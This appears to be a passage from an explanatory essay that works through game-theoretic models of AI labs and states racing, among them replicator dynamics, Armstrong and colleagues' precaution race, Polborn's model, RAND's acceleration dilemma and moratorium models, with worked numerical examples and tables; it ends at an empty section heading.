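A field can become uniform even if nobody calculates a best response. In a large population of firms that compete in random groups of five, with the same payoffs as before, let s be the share that ship. A firm has 4s shippers among its four rivals on average, so its expected payoff is −4s if it holds back and 2 − 4s if it ships. The average payoff across the population is −2s.

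Now suppose that more successful strategies spread, so that the share of shippers grows in proportion to how far their payoff exceeds the average. The excess is (2 − 4s) − (−2s), which is 2(1 − s). Multiplying by s gives the growth of the share,

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s).

This is an example of the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe how a successful type spreads through a population. Growth is slow when shippers are rare, fastest when they are half the population, and slow again when few non-shippers remain. The ratio of shippers to non-shippers grows exponentially at a rate of 2. For the share of shippers to rise from 10% to 90%, this ratio must rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes ln(81)/2, or about 2.2 units of time.

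| Time | Share that ships | Payoff from shipping | Payoff from holding back | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 1.1 | 50% | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 2.2 | 90% | −1.6 | −3.6 | −1.8 |

The firms that ship at the end earn less than the firms that held back at the start. Shipping keeps spreading anyway, because its spread depends only on the gap between the payoffs for shipping and holding back. That gap is always 2, since the general decline lowers both payoffs equally. Shipping can't spread if no firm ships, but even a very small share of shippers will grow.

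Imitation leads to the same equation, even if no firm fails. Suppose each firm occasionally compares itself with another firm chosen at random, and copies a more successful strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. A share 1 − s of firms hold back, and each compares itself with a shipper with probability s. The payoff difference is 2, so firms switch to shipping at the rate 2s(1 − s), given a suitable unit of time.

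We can look for both selection and imitation in the Cauldron tournaments. Players keep one deck for a whole tournament, and only those with good enough records continue to the second day, so the cut is a form of selection. In Orlando, according to the fan site Cards Realm, the Cauldron deck's share rose from 30% on the first day to 54% on the second, and it took six of the top eight places. Players could copy the winners between tournaments, but the deck's share of entrants stayed at about 30% from August to November. Different people entered each event, so the comparison is rough, but imitation seems to have been much weaker than selection.

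Cost may be one reason. Players put time and money into assembling a deck, and professional player Emma Handy told Kotaku in 2017 that anyone who buys the best deck risks seeing its value fall if the publisher bans it. Some players may also have avoided Cauldron despite its success because they expected opponents to be well prepared for it.

### From card players to AI labs

In the AI industry, selection can work through the users, staff and capital that shipping attracts. The share s can then represent the fraction of the industry's resources held by labs that ship. It can rise even if no lab changes its policy, because the labs that hold back shrink. Imitation occurs when the managers of a shrinking lab decide to release models as quickly as their rivals do.

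This is a way of thinking about the industry, not a forecast. The unit of time in the calculation could be a month or a decade. The calculation also tracks only shares, so s would continue to rise even if a scandal made customers and investors leave AI altogether and the whole industry shrank.

The small number of labs causes a more serious difficulty. With five labs, the share that ships can only move in steps of 20%, and one chief executive's decision can change it as much as a long period of gradual selection would. Small numbers can also strengthen the pressure to ship. Suppose a lab gains only 0.5 by shipping but lowers the payoff of all five labs, including itself, by 1. A lab that ships alone ends at −0.5, when it could have held back and got 0. But it is now ahead of its four rivals, which are at −1. If investors back whichever lab is ahead, they will reward shipping even though it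 is not the lab's best response. This effect almost disappears in a large population, because the four harmed rivals are a tiny part of the field and the shipper falls behind the average firm.

Labs also plan ahead, whereas the firms in the replicator equation react only to current payoffs, and Jaffe's newcomers ignore the players who will join later. Foresight doesn't help in a single decision where shipping is strictly dominant, because a lab that foresees the whole decline still does better by shipping. It can help when labs compete repeatedly and can respond to each other's past choices.

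Finally, a lab can copy a rival's release policy overnight but not its researchers, data or computing power, so it may earn much less from the policy than the rival does. Some labs may resist copying even the policy, if their founders or staff joined because they wanted to be careful. Law of Game Design makes a related point about games. Magic players change decks fairly easily, but someone who has spent months assembling an army of miniatures is slow to start another. The same inertia that keeps a cautious lab from shipping at maximum capability could later keep the field from returning to caution once labs ship that way. Researchers have fitted an evolutionary model of this general kind to the choices people make in experimental races.

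### A game with no publisher

The comparison's main weakness is that a card game has an owner. Wizards of the Coast writes the rules of Magic, has data on which decks win, and can remove a card from every official tournament in a day. Sports leagues have similar powers. In NBA basketball, defenders once had to follow individual opponents, so teams gave the ball to one dominant player while everyone else moved out of the way. Law of Game Design recounts that the league ended this by allowing defenders to guard areas of the court.

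Even an owner with full authority may act slowly. Wizards of the Coast banned Vivi Ornitier about ten weeks after the Orlando tournament. In its earlier *Standard and Moving Ban Announcement*, it had refused to make an emergency change because players had already planned their travel and bought their decks. It also thought that the format had not yet reached an equilibrium, and that everyday play was far less lopsided than the top tournaments. Klomparens and colleagues explained that banning Vivi Ornitier alone might have left the Cauldron deck on top, so the publisher banned a second card, and that it banned a third because the red deck might have taken the Cauldron deck's place.

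No one has the authority over AI labs that a card game's publisher has over its game. A government can regulate the labs within its reach, but it can't set the rules for every lab, and it may want its own country's labs to win. A rule against shipping at maximum capability would also be harder to write than a ban on a specific card, because someone would have to determine what each lab's most capable system is and whether the lab has limited it enough.

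## How a prize for coming first and the number of rivals affect safety

In the five-lab example, a lab gains 3 by shipping, no matter who ships first. In a race to build the first AGI, most of the gain might go to the winner. Suppose the five labs compete for a single prize of 15 for the first to ship, and every release still lowers each lab's payoff by 1. If all five ship and are equally fast, each has a one in five chance of the prize. Each lab then wins 3 on average and loses 5 from the five releases, so its expected payoff is −2, as before.

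But now a lab that finishes even a week before the others gets the whole prize, so its expected gain rises from 3 to 15. If it can save that week by skipping tests, it does better to skip them even if the harm it suffers from its own release rises from 1 to almost 13. Its rivals can make the same calculation. If all five labs skip their tests, none gains a lead, so each again expects a gain of 3 but suffers the extra harm.

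### Precaution when only the winner matters

Armstrong and colleagues model this trade-off as a race among n teams. The team with the highest capability minus precaution s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter, because the other teams never finish.

The race has two more parameters, µ and e. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, teams differ widely in capability and cutting precautions does little to close the gap, but when µ is small, the willingness to take risks decides the race. The "enmity" e measures how much a team minds a rival's victory. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. At e = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

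Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to reality in 2013, since developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If all teams take the same precaution s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its precaution by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ. Winning is worth se more than letting an equally careful rival win, so the benefit of the cut is dse/µ. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if the team wins, which comes to d/n on average. Benefit and cost are equal when

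s = µ/(en).

If µ is en or more, the teams take full precautions.

When five teams compete with µ = 1 and e = 1, cutting safety by 0.01 from s = 0.5 gains a team 0.005 in expected utility from a better chance of winning and loses it only 0.002 from a greater risk of disaster. Every team therefore keeps cutting until s = 0.2, where the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. With two teams, the same cut loses a team 0.005, which cancels the gain from a better chance of winning, so they stop at s = 0.5. The cut adds the same chance of winning in both races, but it adds to the risk of disaster only if the team that made it wins, which is less likely with more rivals.

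The result changes if teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability x takes a precaution of x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and with a lead of Δ over the second team it takes a precaution of Δ/e, again up to 1. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own precautions so far that it prefers to let the leader win. More teams also make this race more dangerous, because the average lead is µ/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams join.

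The next table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No capabilities** | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| **Its own capability** | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| **Every capability** | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every column. Whether openness (teams know every capability) is safer than secrecy (each team knows only its own) depends on the enmity. Openness is safer at e = 0.5. At e = 1 the two are equally dangerous here, and secrecy becomes safer once µ is above 1. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later studied the same three kinds of knowledge in races between states.

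More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams gamble in this case, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that merging teams would usually help, and so would building trust between them, which lowers e. They saw little hope of changing µ except by steering research towards methods where risk-taking brings little advantage. Nobody knows the values of µ and e for real labs, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. The model also allows only two outcomes, success and disaster.

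### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study a similar trade-off in how firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it arrives.

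A calculation much simpler than their model shows how this can happen. Each of *n* equally rich firms puts a share *a* of its resources into speed. Its chance of coming first is its speed divided by the total speed of all firms. Its AGI is safe with probability 1 − *a*, and the firm earns 1 if it comes first with a safe AGI and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, each firm puts (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1) of its resources into speed. This share, which is also the chance of doom, is 33% with two firms and 44% with five.

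The paper also finds a critical market size, above which the race is so dangerous that reaching AGI has a negative expected value for a firm. In smaller markets, the expected value is positive. In an account of the research by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that firms in the larger markets keep racing "because other firms are racing". A firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes doom, so it may as well try to win.

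Suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, doom costs every firm 50, and the chance of doom is 20% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 8 − 10 = −2, which is worse than the 0 each firm would get if nobody built AGI. Losing to a rival is worth −10. If five equal firms are racing, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it expects 8/5 − 10 = −8.4 if it stays in the race and −10 if it leaves.

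The expected loss from doom is 10 in both cases, so it does not affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a similar result. In its model, a catastrophe hits all players, so the loss cancels out when a player decides when to deploy, and making it larger does not deter the race.

But the expected loss from doom cancels out only if a firm's departure leaves the risk unchanged. If the other four firms raced less fiercely and the chance of doom fell to 15%, the departing firm would expect a payoff of −7.5, which is better than staying. In this example, leaving is better if it lowers the risk by more than 3.2 percentage points. The argument for staying is therefore strongest in a crowded market, where one departure changes the risk little, and weakest for one of two or three leading labs.

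According to the Harris School of Public Policy, the model helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and call for regulation while they invest billions in development. Common rules would reduce the pressure on every firm to neglect safety, so a firm could support them out of self-interest. But executives might also have other reasons, such as burdening smaller competitors, and their statements alone don't show which reason applies.

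### What policy could change in this race

Limiting firms' access to resources such as chips doesn't always reduce the danger. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Above the critical market size, it also makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Below that size, it makes AGI safer, because the firms can do more safety work alongside their work on speed. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with only a few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

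The result on fragmentation implies that consolidation would reduce the risk, although it raises antitrust objections. In the small calculation, cutting the number of firms from five to two lowers the chance of doom from 44% to 33%. The calculation leaves out the benefits customers would lose from weaker competition and any benefits people would miss if AGI came later.

One firm can also improve the race by committing itself to caution, provided its rivals believe it. In the calculation with two firms, each puts a third of its resources into speed and expects a payoff of 0.333. If one firm commits to putting only 30% into speed, its rival's best response falls to about 32%. The cautious firm then expects 0.336 and its rival 0.351, so both gain, though the rival gains more. Too much caution leaves the first firm worse off than making no commitment. If it commits to 20%, its payoff drops to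 0.327.

The firm must also be unable to break its promise. Once its rival has settled on 32%, the first firm would do better to return to about 33%, so no one who understood its incentives would believe a promise it could quietly break.

A government could instead enter the race with a project that puts safety first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can help in some environments, and according to the Harris School's account, it could also encourage private firms to be more careful. But it also adds a competitor. Suppose the public project joins the two firms in the calculation, has the same resources as each of them, and puts 10% of those resources into speed. The private firms then raise their share from 33% to 36%, and the overall chance of doom falls only from 33.3% to 32.8%. The project would do more good if a private firm minded losing to it less than losing to a commercial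 rival, for example because the government shared the results.

### When extra rivals reduce the danger

Polborn, who co-wrote that paper, had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), N players each choose how powerful to make their own version of a technology by tightening or loosening the restrictions on it. If the most powerful version passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance, a catastrophe hits all the players. Otherwise they compete for a prize, and more powerful versions are more likely to win it.

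This is close to a decision about capability at release. Several players can have a product in use at the same time, and the restrictions on each product determine how well it competes. In the race Armstrong and colleagues describe, by contrast, there is only ever one AI.

If player i chooses power xᵢ, its chance of winning the prize is xᵢ^α divided by the sum of x^α over all players, where α measures how decisive a lead is. With two players, a 1% lead in power raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 50.7% if α = 3, and to 57% if α = 30. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

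A catastrophe gives each player −1, losing gives 0, and winning gives π, which can differ between players. A player with π = 0.1 would accept a risk of catastrophe up to a tenth as large as its chance of winning. Polborn illustrates this with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, whose colleagues feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton first said that accepting Nazi rule would be better than taking any chance of ending humanity, which corresponds to π = 0. He later said he would go ahead if the risk was below about three in a million.

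In this model, a player that is less powerful than the leader always gains by catching up. The leader has already created the danger, so catching up improves the player's chance of winning without adding any risk. All players therefore end up equally powerful, even if some are far more worried about the danger than others.

If everyone has already chosen the maximum, nobody gains by pulling back, so universal maximum power is always an equilibrium. A lower common level x can also be an equilibrium, but only if no player wants to go beyond it. The player with the highest π has the most to gain from doing so, which means that the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. For that player, the lower level has to satisfy

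(N − 1)απ/(N² + Nπ) ≤ ε,

where ε is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls when the most powerful version becomes 1% more powerful. When a lead is decisive enough, no lower level satisfies this condition, and every player chooses the maximum even if they all care far more about survival than about winning.

With two players, α = 3 and π = 0.1, the left side is 0.3/4.2, or 0.071. If the risk of catastrophe q rises in proportion to x, ε is q/(1 − q), and the safest equilibrium has a risk of 6.7%. The next table gives this risk for other cases, assuming the maximum is well above these levels.

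| Players | Risk with α = 3 | Risk with α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 6.7% | 42% |
| **5** | 4.7% | 38% |
| **10** | 3.4% | 34% |

The figures for five and ten players are higher than those from Polborn's formula, because the condition above rules out only small increases in power. With five players and α = 3, the formula gives a risk of 4.5%, but at that level a player would gain by making its version 50% more powerful. The table uses the lowest risk at which no player would gain from any increase, large or small. This stricter test weakens the effect of extra players, especially when α = 30, but doesn't reverse it.

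The most reckless player can have a large effect on the risk. If all five players have π = 0.01 and α is 3, the safest equilibrium has a risk of about 0.5%. If one of them has π = 0.1 instead, the risk rises to 4.7% for everybody.

Extra players make the safest equilibrium safer because they make it harder to win by taking risks. If N players start equally powerful, one that becomes 1% more powerful raises its chance of winning by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. With α = 3, that is 0.75 points against one rival but only 0.48 against four. As Polborn points out, the catastrophe is just as bad for the player in both cases. Competition is therefore least safe with two players. A single developer would be safer than any number of competing ones, since it has nobody to beat.

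### Why the models disagree about numbers

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's recklessness matters only if the team wins, so the expected harm from a cut in safety falls as the number of teams grows. In Polborn's model, the most powerful version of an AI puts everyone at risk even if its developer loses the competition, so having more rivals does not reduce the chance that recklessness leads to a catastrophe.

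Polborn's result also depends on the prize being small compared with the catastrophe. He assumes that π is at most 1 and argues that almost nobody would accept an even chance of victory or extinction for any prize. But he also applies the model to lesser disasters, such as AI rapidly replacing most jobs. For a lab, the disaster could be a scandal that hurts it much less than winning would help it. With π = 10 and α = 3, the risk in the safest equilibrium rises from 56% with two players to 62% with five. When the prize is large, most of what a player would lose in a catastrophe is its chance of winning, and that chance is smaller when there are more players.

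The result on fragmentation by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues depends on the firms sharing a fixed pool of resources. A new lab that attracts new investors also adds to the pool, so its entry combines the effects of fragmentation and greater total resources.

In the original five-lab example, the number of labs does not affect how any of them behaves, but the total harm grows with every release. Polborn's model leaves out this growth because its danger depends only on the most powerful version. If every new product carried its own chance of an accident, extra labs could increase the total risk even as each lab became more careful.

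It is unclear which account fits the AI industry best. Several labs already sell competing AI models, which favours Polborn's account, but a race that ends with the first AGI would be closer to the other two. The effect of a merger between labs could therefore depend on whether the main danger comes from AI models already on sale or from a system that only the winner will build.

### Dominant strategies and equilibrium levels

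A prize can make shipping a dominant strategy when labs choose only whether to ship. In the example with a prize of 15 and equally fast labs, shipping raises a lab's payoff by 14 if no other lab ships and by 2 if all four other labs do. But the three models also let players choose how much speed, precaution or power to use, and the best amount depends on what their rivals choose.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, suppose that µ = 1, e = 1 and neither of two teams knows its own or its rival's capability. A team's best level of precaution is then 0.82 if its rival takes full precautions, 0.5 if its rival chooses 0.5, and 0.33 if its rival takes none. If both teams took full precautions, each would do better by cutting them a little, but neither would abandon precautions altogether, even if its rival did. It is an equilibrium for both teams to choose 0.5, but 0.5 is not a dominant strategy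 because a team's best level depends on its rival's.

Above the critical market size in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms stay in the race because others are racing, which matches the weak claim. In the numerical example, a firm that knew nobody else would build AGI would get −2 from building it and 0 from staying out, so it would stay out. It might still build AGI if the lack of competition let it make the AGI safer. In that case, its rivals would have affected how fast it moved but not whether it took part.

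Polborn's model comes closest to predicting that players will ship at maximum capability, but choosing the maximum is not a dominant strategy there either. Against more restrained rivals, a player does better to be only somewhat more powerful than they are, because going further adds danger without much improving its chances of winning. With two players, α = 30 and π = 0.1, the best response to a rival that creates a 1% risk is to raise the risk to about 1.2%, which makes victory almost certain. The rival then gains by overtaking, and the two stop only when the risk reaches about 42% or they reach the maximum, whichever comes first.

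## When shipping is only the best response to others who ship

In the original five-lab example, a lab ships even if it is certain that the other four will hold back. A modest change in the payoffs makes its choice depend on what the others do, although the labs may look exactly the same to an outside observer.

### Three games for five labs

Suppose that a lab gains only 0.5 by shipping and that each release still lowers every lab's payoff by 1. A lab that holds back also loses 0.4 for each rival that ships, because some of its customers and staff leave for that rival. If m rivals ship, the lab gets −1.4m by holding back and 0.5 − (m + 1) by shipping. Shipping therefore changes its payoff by 0.4m − 0.5, which is negative if at most one rival ships and positive if two or more do.

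This is an assurance game. If all five labs hold back, each gets 0, and a lab that shipped alone would get −0.5, so all five holding back is an equilibrium. All five shipping is also an equilibrium, because each lab then gets −4.5 and would get −5.6 if it alone held back.

In a game of *chicken*, each player wants to do the opposite of the others. The name comes from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Suppose the market has room for only a few products. A lab gains 0.75 by shipping rather than holding back if no rival ships, and 0.5 less for each rival that does. Of five labs, two then ship and three hold back. Each of the two gains 0.25 by shipping, and a third would lose 0.25 by joining them.

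The table shows how much a lab gains by shipping instead of holding back in each game.

| Rivals that ship | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original social dilemma** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Assurance game** | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| **Chicken** | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.25 |

If we saw all five labs shipping, we could rule out this game of chicken, but we couldn't tell the social dilemma from the assurance game, because we wouldn't see what any lab would do if its rivals stopped. Restraint is ambiguous too, since three labs that hold back may be cautious or may have found the market too crowded.

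Chicken also rewards a lab for committing itself early. Any two of the five labs could be the ones that ship, and a lab that convinces its rivals it will ship whatever happens gives them a reason to stay out. If each release takes 1 from every other lab, the two that ship end at −0.75 and the other three at −2, so all five would prefer that nobody shipped. (The earlier example in which each rival's release cut a lab's gain by 0.6 was also a game of chicken, with four labs shipping.)

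In the assurance game, a lab can do best by holding back even if it isn't certain that all four rivals will. Its gain from shipping rises linearly with the number of rivals that ship, so its best choice depends only on the expected number. Holding back is better when that number is below 1.25, which means a chance below about 31% for each rival if all are equally likely to ship.

This game is unstable when some labs ship and others hold back. Suppose two labs ship and three hold back. Each of the two has only one shipping rival and would do better to stop, while each of the three has two and would do better to ship. Everyone ends up holding back if one of the two stops first, or shipping if one of the three ships first.

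### When acceleration is dominant in RAND's model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find both a prisoner’s dilemma and an assurance game in the same model. Their paper, written for RAND, considers two countries, such as the United States and China. Each country chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them will build AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B.

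Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the careful one comes first with probability x, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI and war.

Against a careful rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. Acceleration is therefore dominant if

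(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left side, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. If its rival accelerates, a country always does better by accelerating too, because it incurs c either way and accelerating can only improve its chance of coming first.

For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the left side is 2. If both countries are careful, each expects 6. With c = 1, a country that accelerates alone expects 7, so both accelerate and each expects 5. With c = 3, a country that accelerates alone expects 5, so each country prefers to stay careful if its rival does. But if its rival accelerates, a country expects 1 by staying careful and 3 by accelerating, so it accelerates too.

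The result depends on c being the same whether one country accelerates or both do, an assumption Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. Suppose instead that each side suffers a harm of 1 if one country accelerates and 4 if both do. On net, accelerating then gains a country 1 against a careful rival and loses it 1 against an accelerating one, so the game becomes chicken. In the original model, chicken can arise only if c is negative, meaning that accelerating would make the world safer, which Abraham and colleagues consider implausible.

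The countries can also invest over many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress until it does. Suppose each country picks one pace and keeps it, with c = 3 and p = 0.9. On average, nine rounds pass before AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium unless accelerating alone earns a country more than 0.11 extra per round. Over nine rounds, that extra adds up to about 1, enough to offset the amount by which c exceeds 2.

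*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the dominant equilibrium is for the United States and China to sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes existential risks that accumulate. In both RAND models, a shared danger can lead the players to restrain themselves.

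### A model in which states choose a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines when two states would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In its model, if a state that races wins, its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses gives up speed but makes its system perfectly safe. A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, and each side loses C in a catastrophe.

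Take two equally capable states with W = 1, so the loser gets nothing. At low technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1 in the model), racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), compared with 0.5 if it pauses too. These payoffs are equal when C is about 1.6. Racing is dominant below that value, and above it a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium.

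The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give the following ranges of C for equally capable states.

| Assumptions | Racing is dominant | Both outcomes are equilibria | Pausing is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **W = 1, σ = 0.1** | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| **W = 1, σ = 0.2** | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| **W = 0.7, σ = 0.1** | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

Greater uncertainty favours a pause because cutting safety then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. A smaller advantage for the winner also favours a pause.

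In RAND's model a country never stays careful against an accelerating rival, but in Roussel and colleagues' model a state does if C is high enough. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about the source of the danger. Abraham and colleagues subtract c from both countries' payoffs as soon as either accelerates. Roussel and colleagues, like Armstrong and colleagues before them, make the danger depend on the winner's precautions, so a careful state still makes the world safer if it wins.

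When one state is far more capable than the other, the leader can prefer to pause and the laggard to race, whatever the other does, which makes the game neither a dilemma nor an assurance game. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, this happens for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". Building trust would not end it, because the laggard wants to race even if it is certain that the leader has paused.

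Two assumptions may make a moratorium look easier than it is: that pausing removes the danger entirely, and that a state can gain speed only by accepting more danger, at a fixed rate. If racing still raised the chance of winning from 50% to 82% but carried a risk of only 1%, it would remain dominant until a catastrophe was about 38 times as bad as a safe win is good.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious. They point to President Biden's 2023 order that developers share the results of safety tests, and to the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. But Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, note that President Trump rescinded Biden's order in one of his first acts in office. Public concern may have grown, but the policy of one of the two leading states has not moved steadily towards a pause.

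### From states to companies

The central comparison in RAND's model also applies to labs, which can weigh the increase in their chance of coming first, multiplied by the value of being first, against the danger their haste creates for everyone, including themselves. The number of players changes this comparison less than we might expect. When x is 0.25, an accelerating player is three times as likely to win as a careful rival. If the same ratio holds against each of four careful rivals, accelerating raises the player's chance of winning from 20% to 43%. With A − B = 8, that increase is worth 1.8, compared with 2 in the two-player game.

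Trust is harder when there are more labs. If one reckless lab is enough to endanger everyone, a careful lab with four rivals has to rely on all of them. If each rival independently holds back with a probability of 90%, the chance that all four do is 66%.

Companies also have reasons to ship that get little weight in the models of states. Their interim returns are sales, and the lab with the best product on the market usually sells the most. In the RAND example with c = 3, those returns could lead companies to ship even though the danger is large enough to support restraint. A company also can't lose more money than it is worth, while a state counts the damage to its whole population. Both differences make the dilemma more likely for companies, unless their managers give great weight to the public's safety or to their own.

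Unlike states, however, labs are subject to a government. Roussel and colleagues note that they treat each state as one rational actor, although its policy results from many smaller games inside the country. The labs play one of those games. The race could therefore be an assurance game between the United States and China but a social dilemma between the labs within each country. In that case, two governments that trusted each other could impose a pause that none of their labs would have chosen alone.

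### The argument that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and revise them in three steps. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters.

| | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **After counting the risks of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
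| **After doubting that a lead is decisive** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **After adding the benefits of cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is an assurance game, but the game becomes one only at the last step. Lowering the payoff from a mutual race makes the outcome worse and leaves racing strictly dominant. Lowering the payoff from racing while the rival holds back makes it equal to the payoff from mutual restraint, so racing is still weakly dominant and any doubt about the rival is enough to favor racing. The last step counts benefits of cooperation that the two sides would still have to arrange.

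A stronger version of the argument would subtract the danger from the payoff of racing alone, since a lone racer could also lose control of what it builds. RAND's model does this with the term c. Whether the subtraction is large enough depends on four disputed premises.

### Would anyone want to race alone?

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Each horse may contain treasure or hostile soldiers. The fact that other cities are hurrying does not prove that hurrying is wise, even for a selfish city.

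Suppose that building superintelligence safely is worth 1 to the builder, that a catastrophe is a loss of D for everyone, and that the probability of catastrophe is q whoever builds it. If nobody builds it, each side gets 0. A player that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q) − qD, which is positive only if q is below 1/(1 + D). If a catastrophe is 4 times as bad as success is good, a player would build alone at any risk below 20%. If it is 19 times as bad, the player would build alone only at a risk below 5%.

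The best reply is that the people in charge may believe the risk is below the limit. Someone who puts q at 1% and D at 19 faces a prisoner's dilemma by their own estimates, provided they also think a race would leave both sides worse off than waiting. Telling them they have misunderstood the game would be a mistake, because the disagreement is about the risk. A leader who expects an enormous benefit from success, such as a much longer life, would also accept a higher risk.

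This reply is stronger for ordinary products, because a lab that releases a faulty chatbot or coding tool will probably survive. The shared danger can then be too small to stop a lab from shipping alone, even if the same lab would refuse to build superintelligence alone.

### What is a lead worth?

In RAND's inequality, a smaller gap between first and second place makes acceleration less attractive. Arbel and Tokson argue that the gap in AI is small because the competition has no finish line and knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining its methods. The release still showed rivals that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later. Competitors can also train on the outputs of another company's model, which is called distillation. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic documented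 distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies that involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

This argument applies even more strongly to shipping than to development. A lab that sells access to its best model lets its rivals study the outputs, so each release gives away part of its lead. Using the model only internally gives away less, though spies or departing staff may still take the lab's methods elsewhere.

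But a lead doesn't have to last to be profitable. Four months with the best product may bring in enough revenue to justify a release, even if every competitor then catches up. Arbel and Tokson make a good case against lasting dominance, which is what governments usually mean by winning, and a weaker one against the commercial reasons to ship.

A more serious objection is that AI might begin to improve itself, so that a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns normally diminish and that hardware and electricity would limit the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage may require a large lead, such as being at level 30 when rivals are at level 15. Before the leader got that far ahead, they argue, rivals could steal its model or sabotage the project. These arguments do not rule out a decisive lead, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum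 do not claim that they do.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and use that assumption to argue against racing. A system could overpower every rival only if its capabilities rose very quickly, which would also leave its developers the least time to learn to control it. The prize and the danger would therefore grow together. In the RAND example with c = 3, doubling both raises the prize (A − B) from 2 to 4 and the danger (c) from 3 to 6, so the game stays an assurance game. It would become a dilemma only if the prize grew fast enough to exceed the danger. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to expect the two to be linked, but they don't measure how closely.

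### What if a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe?

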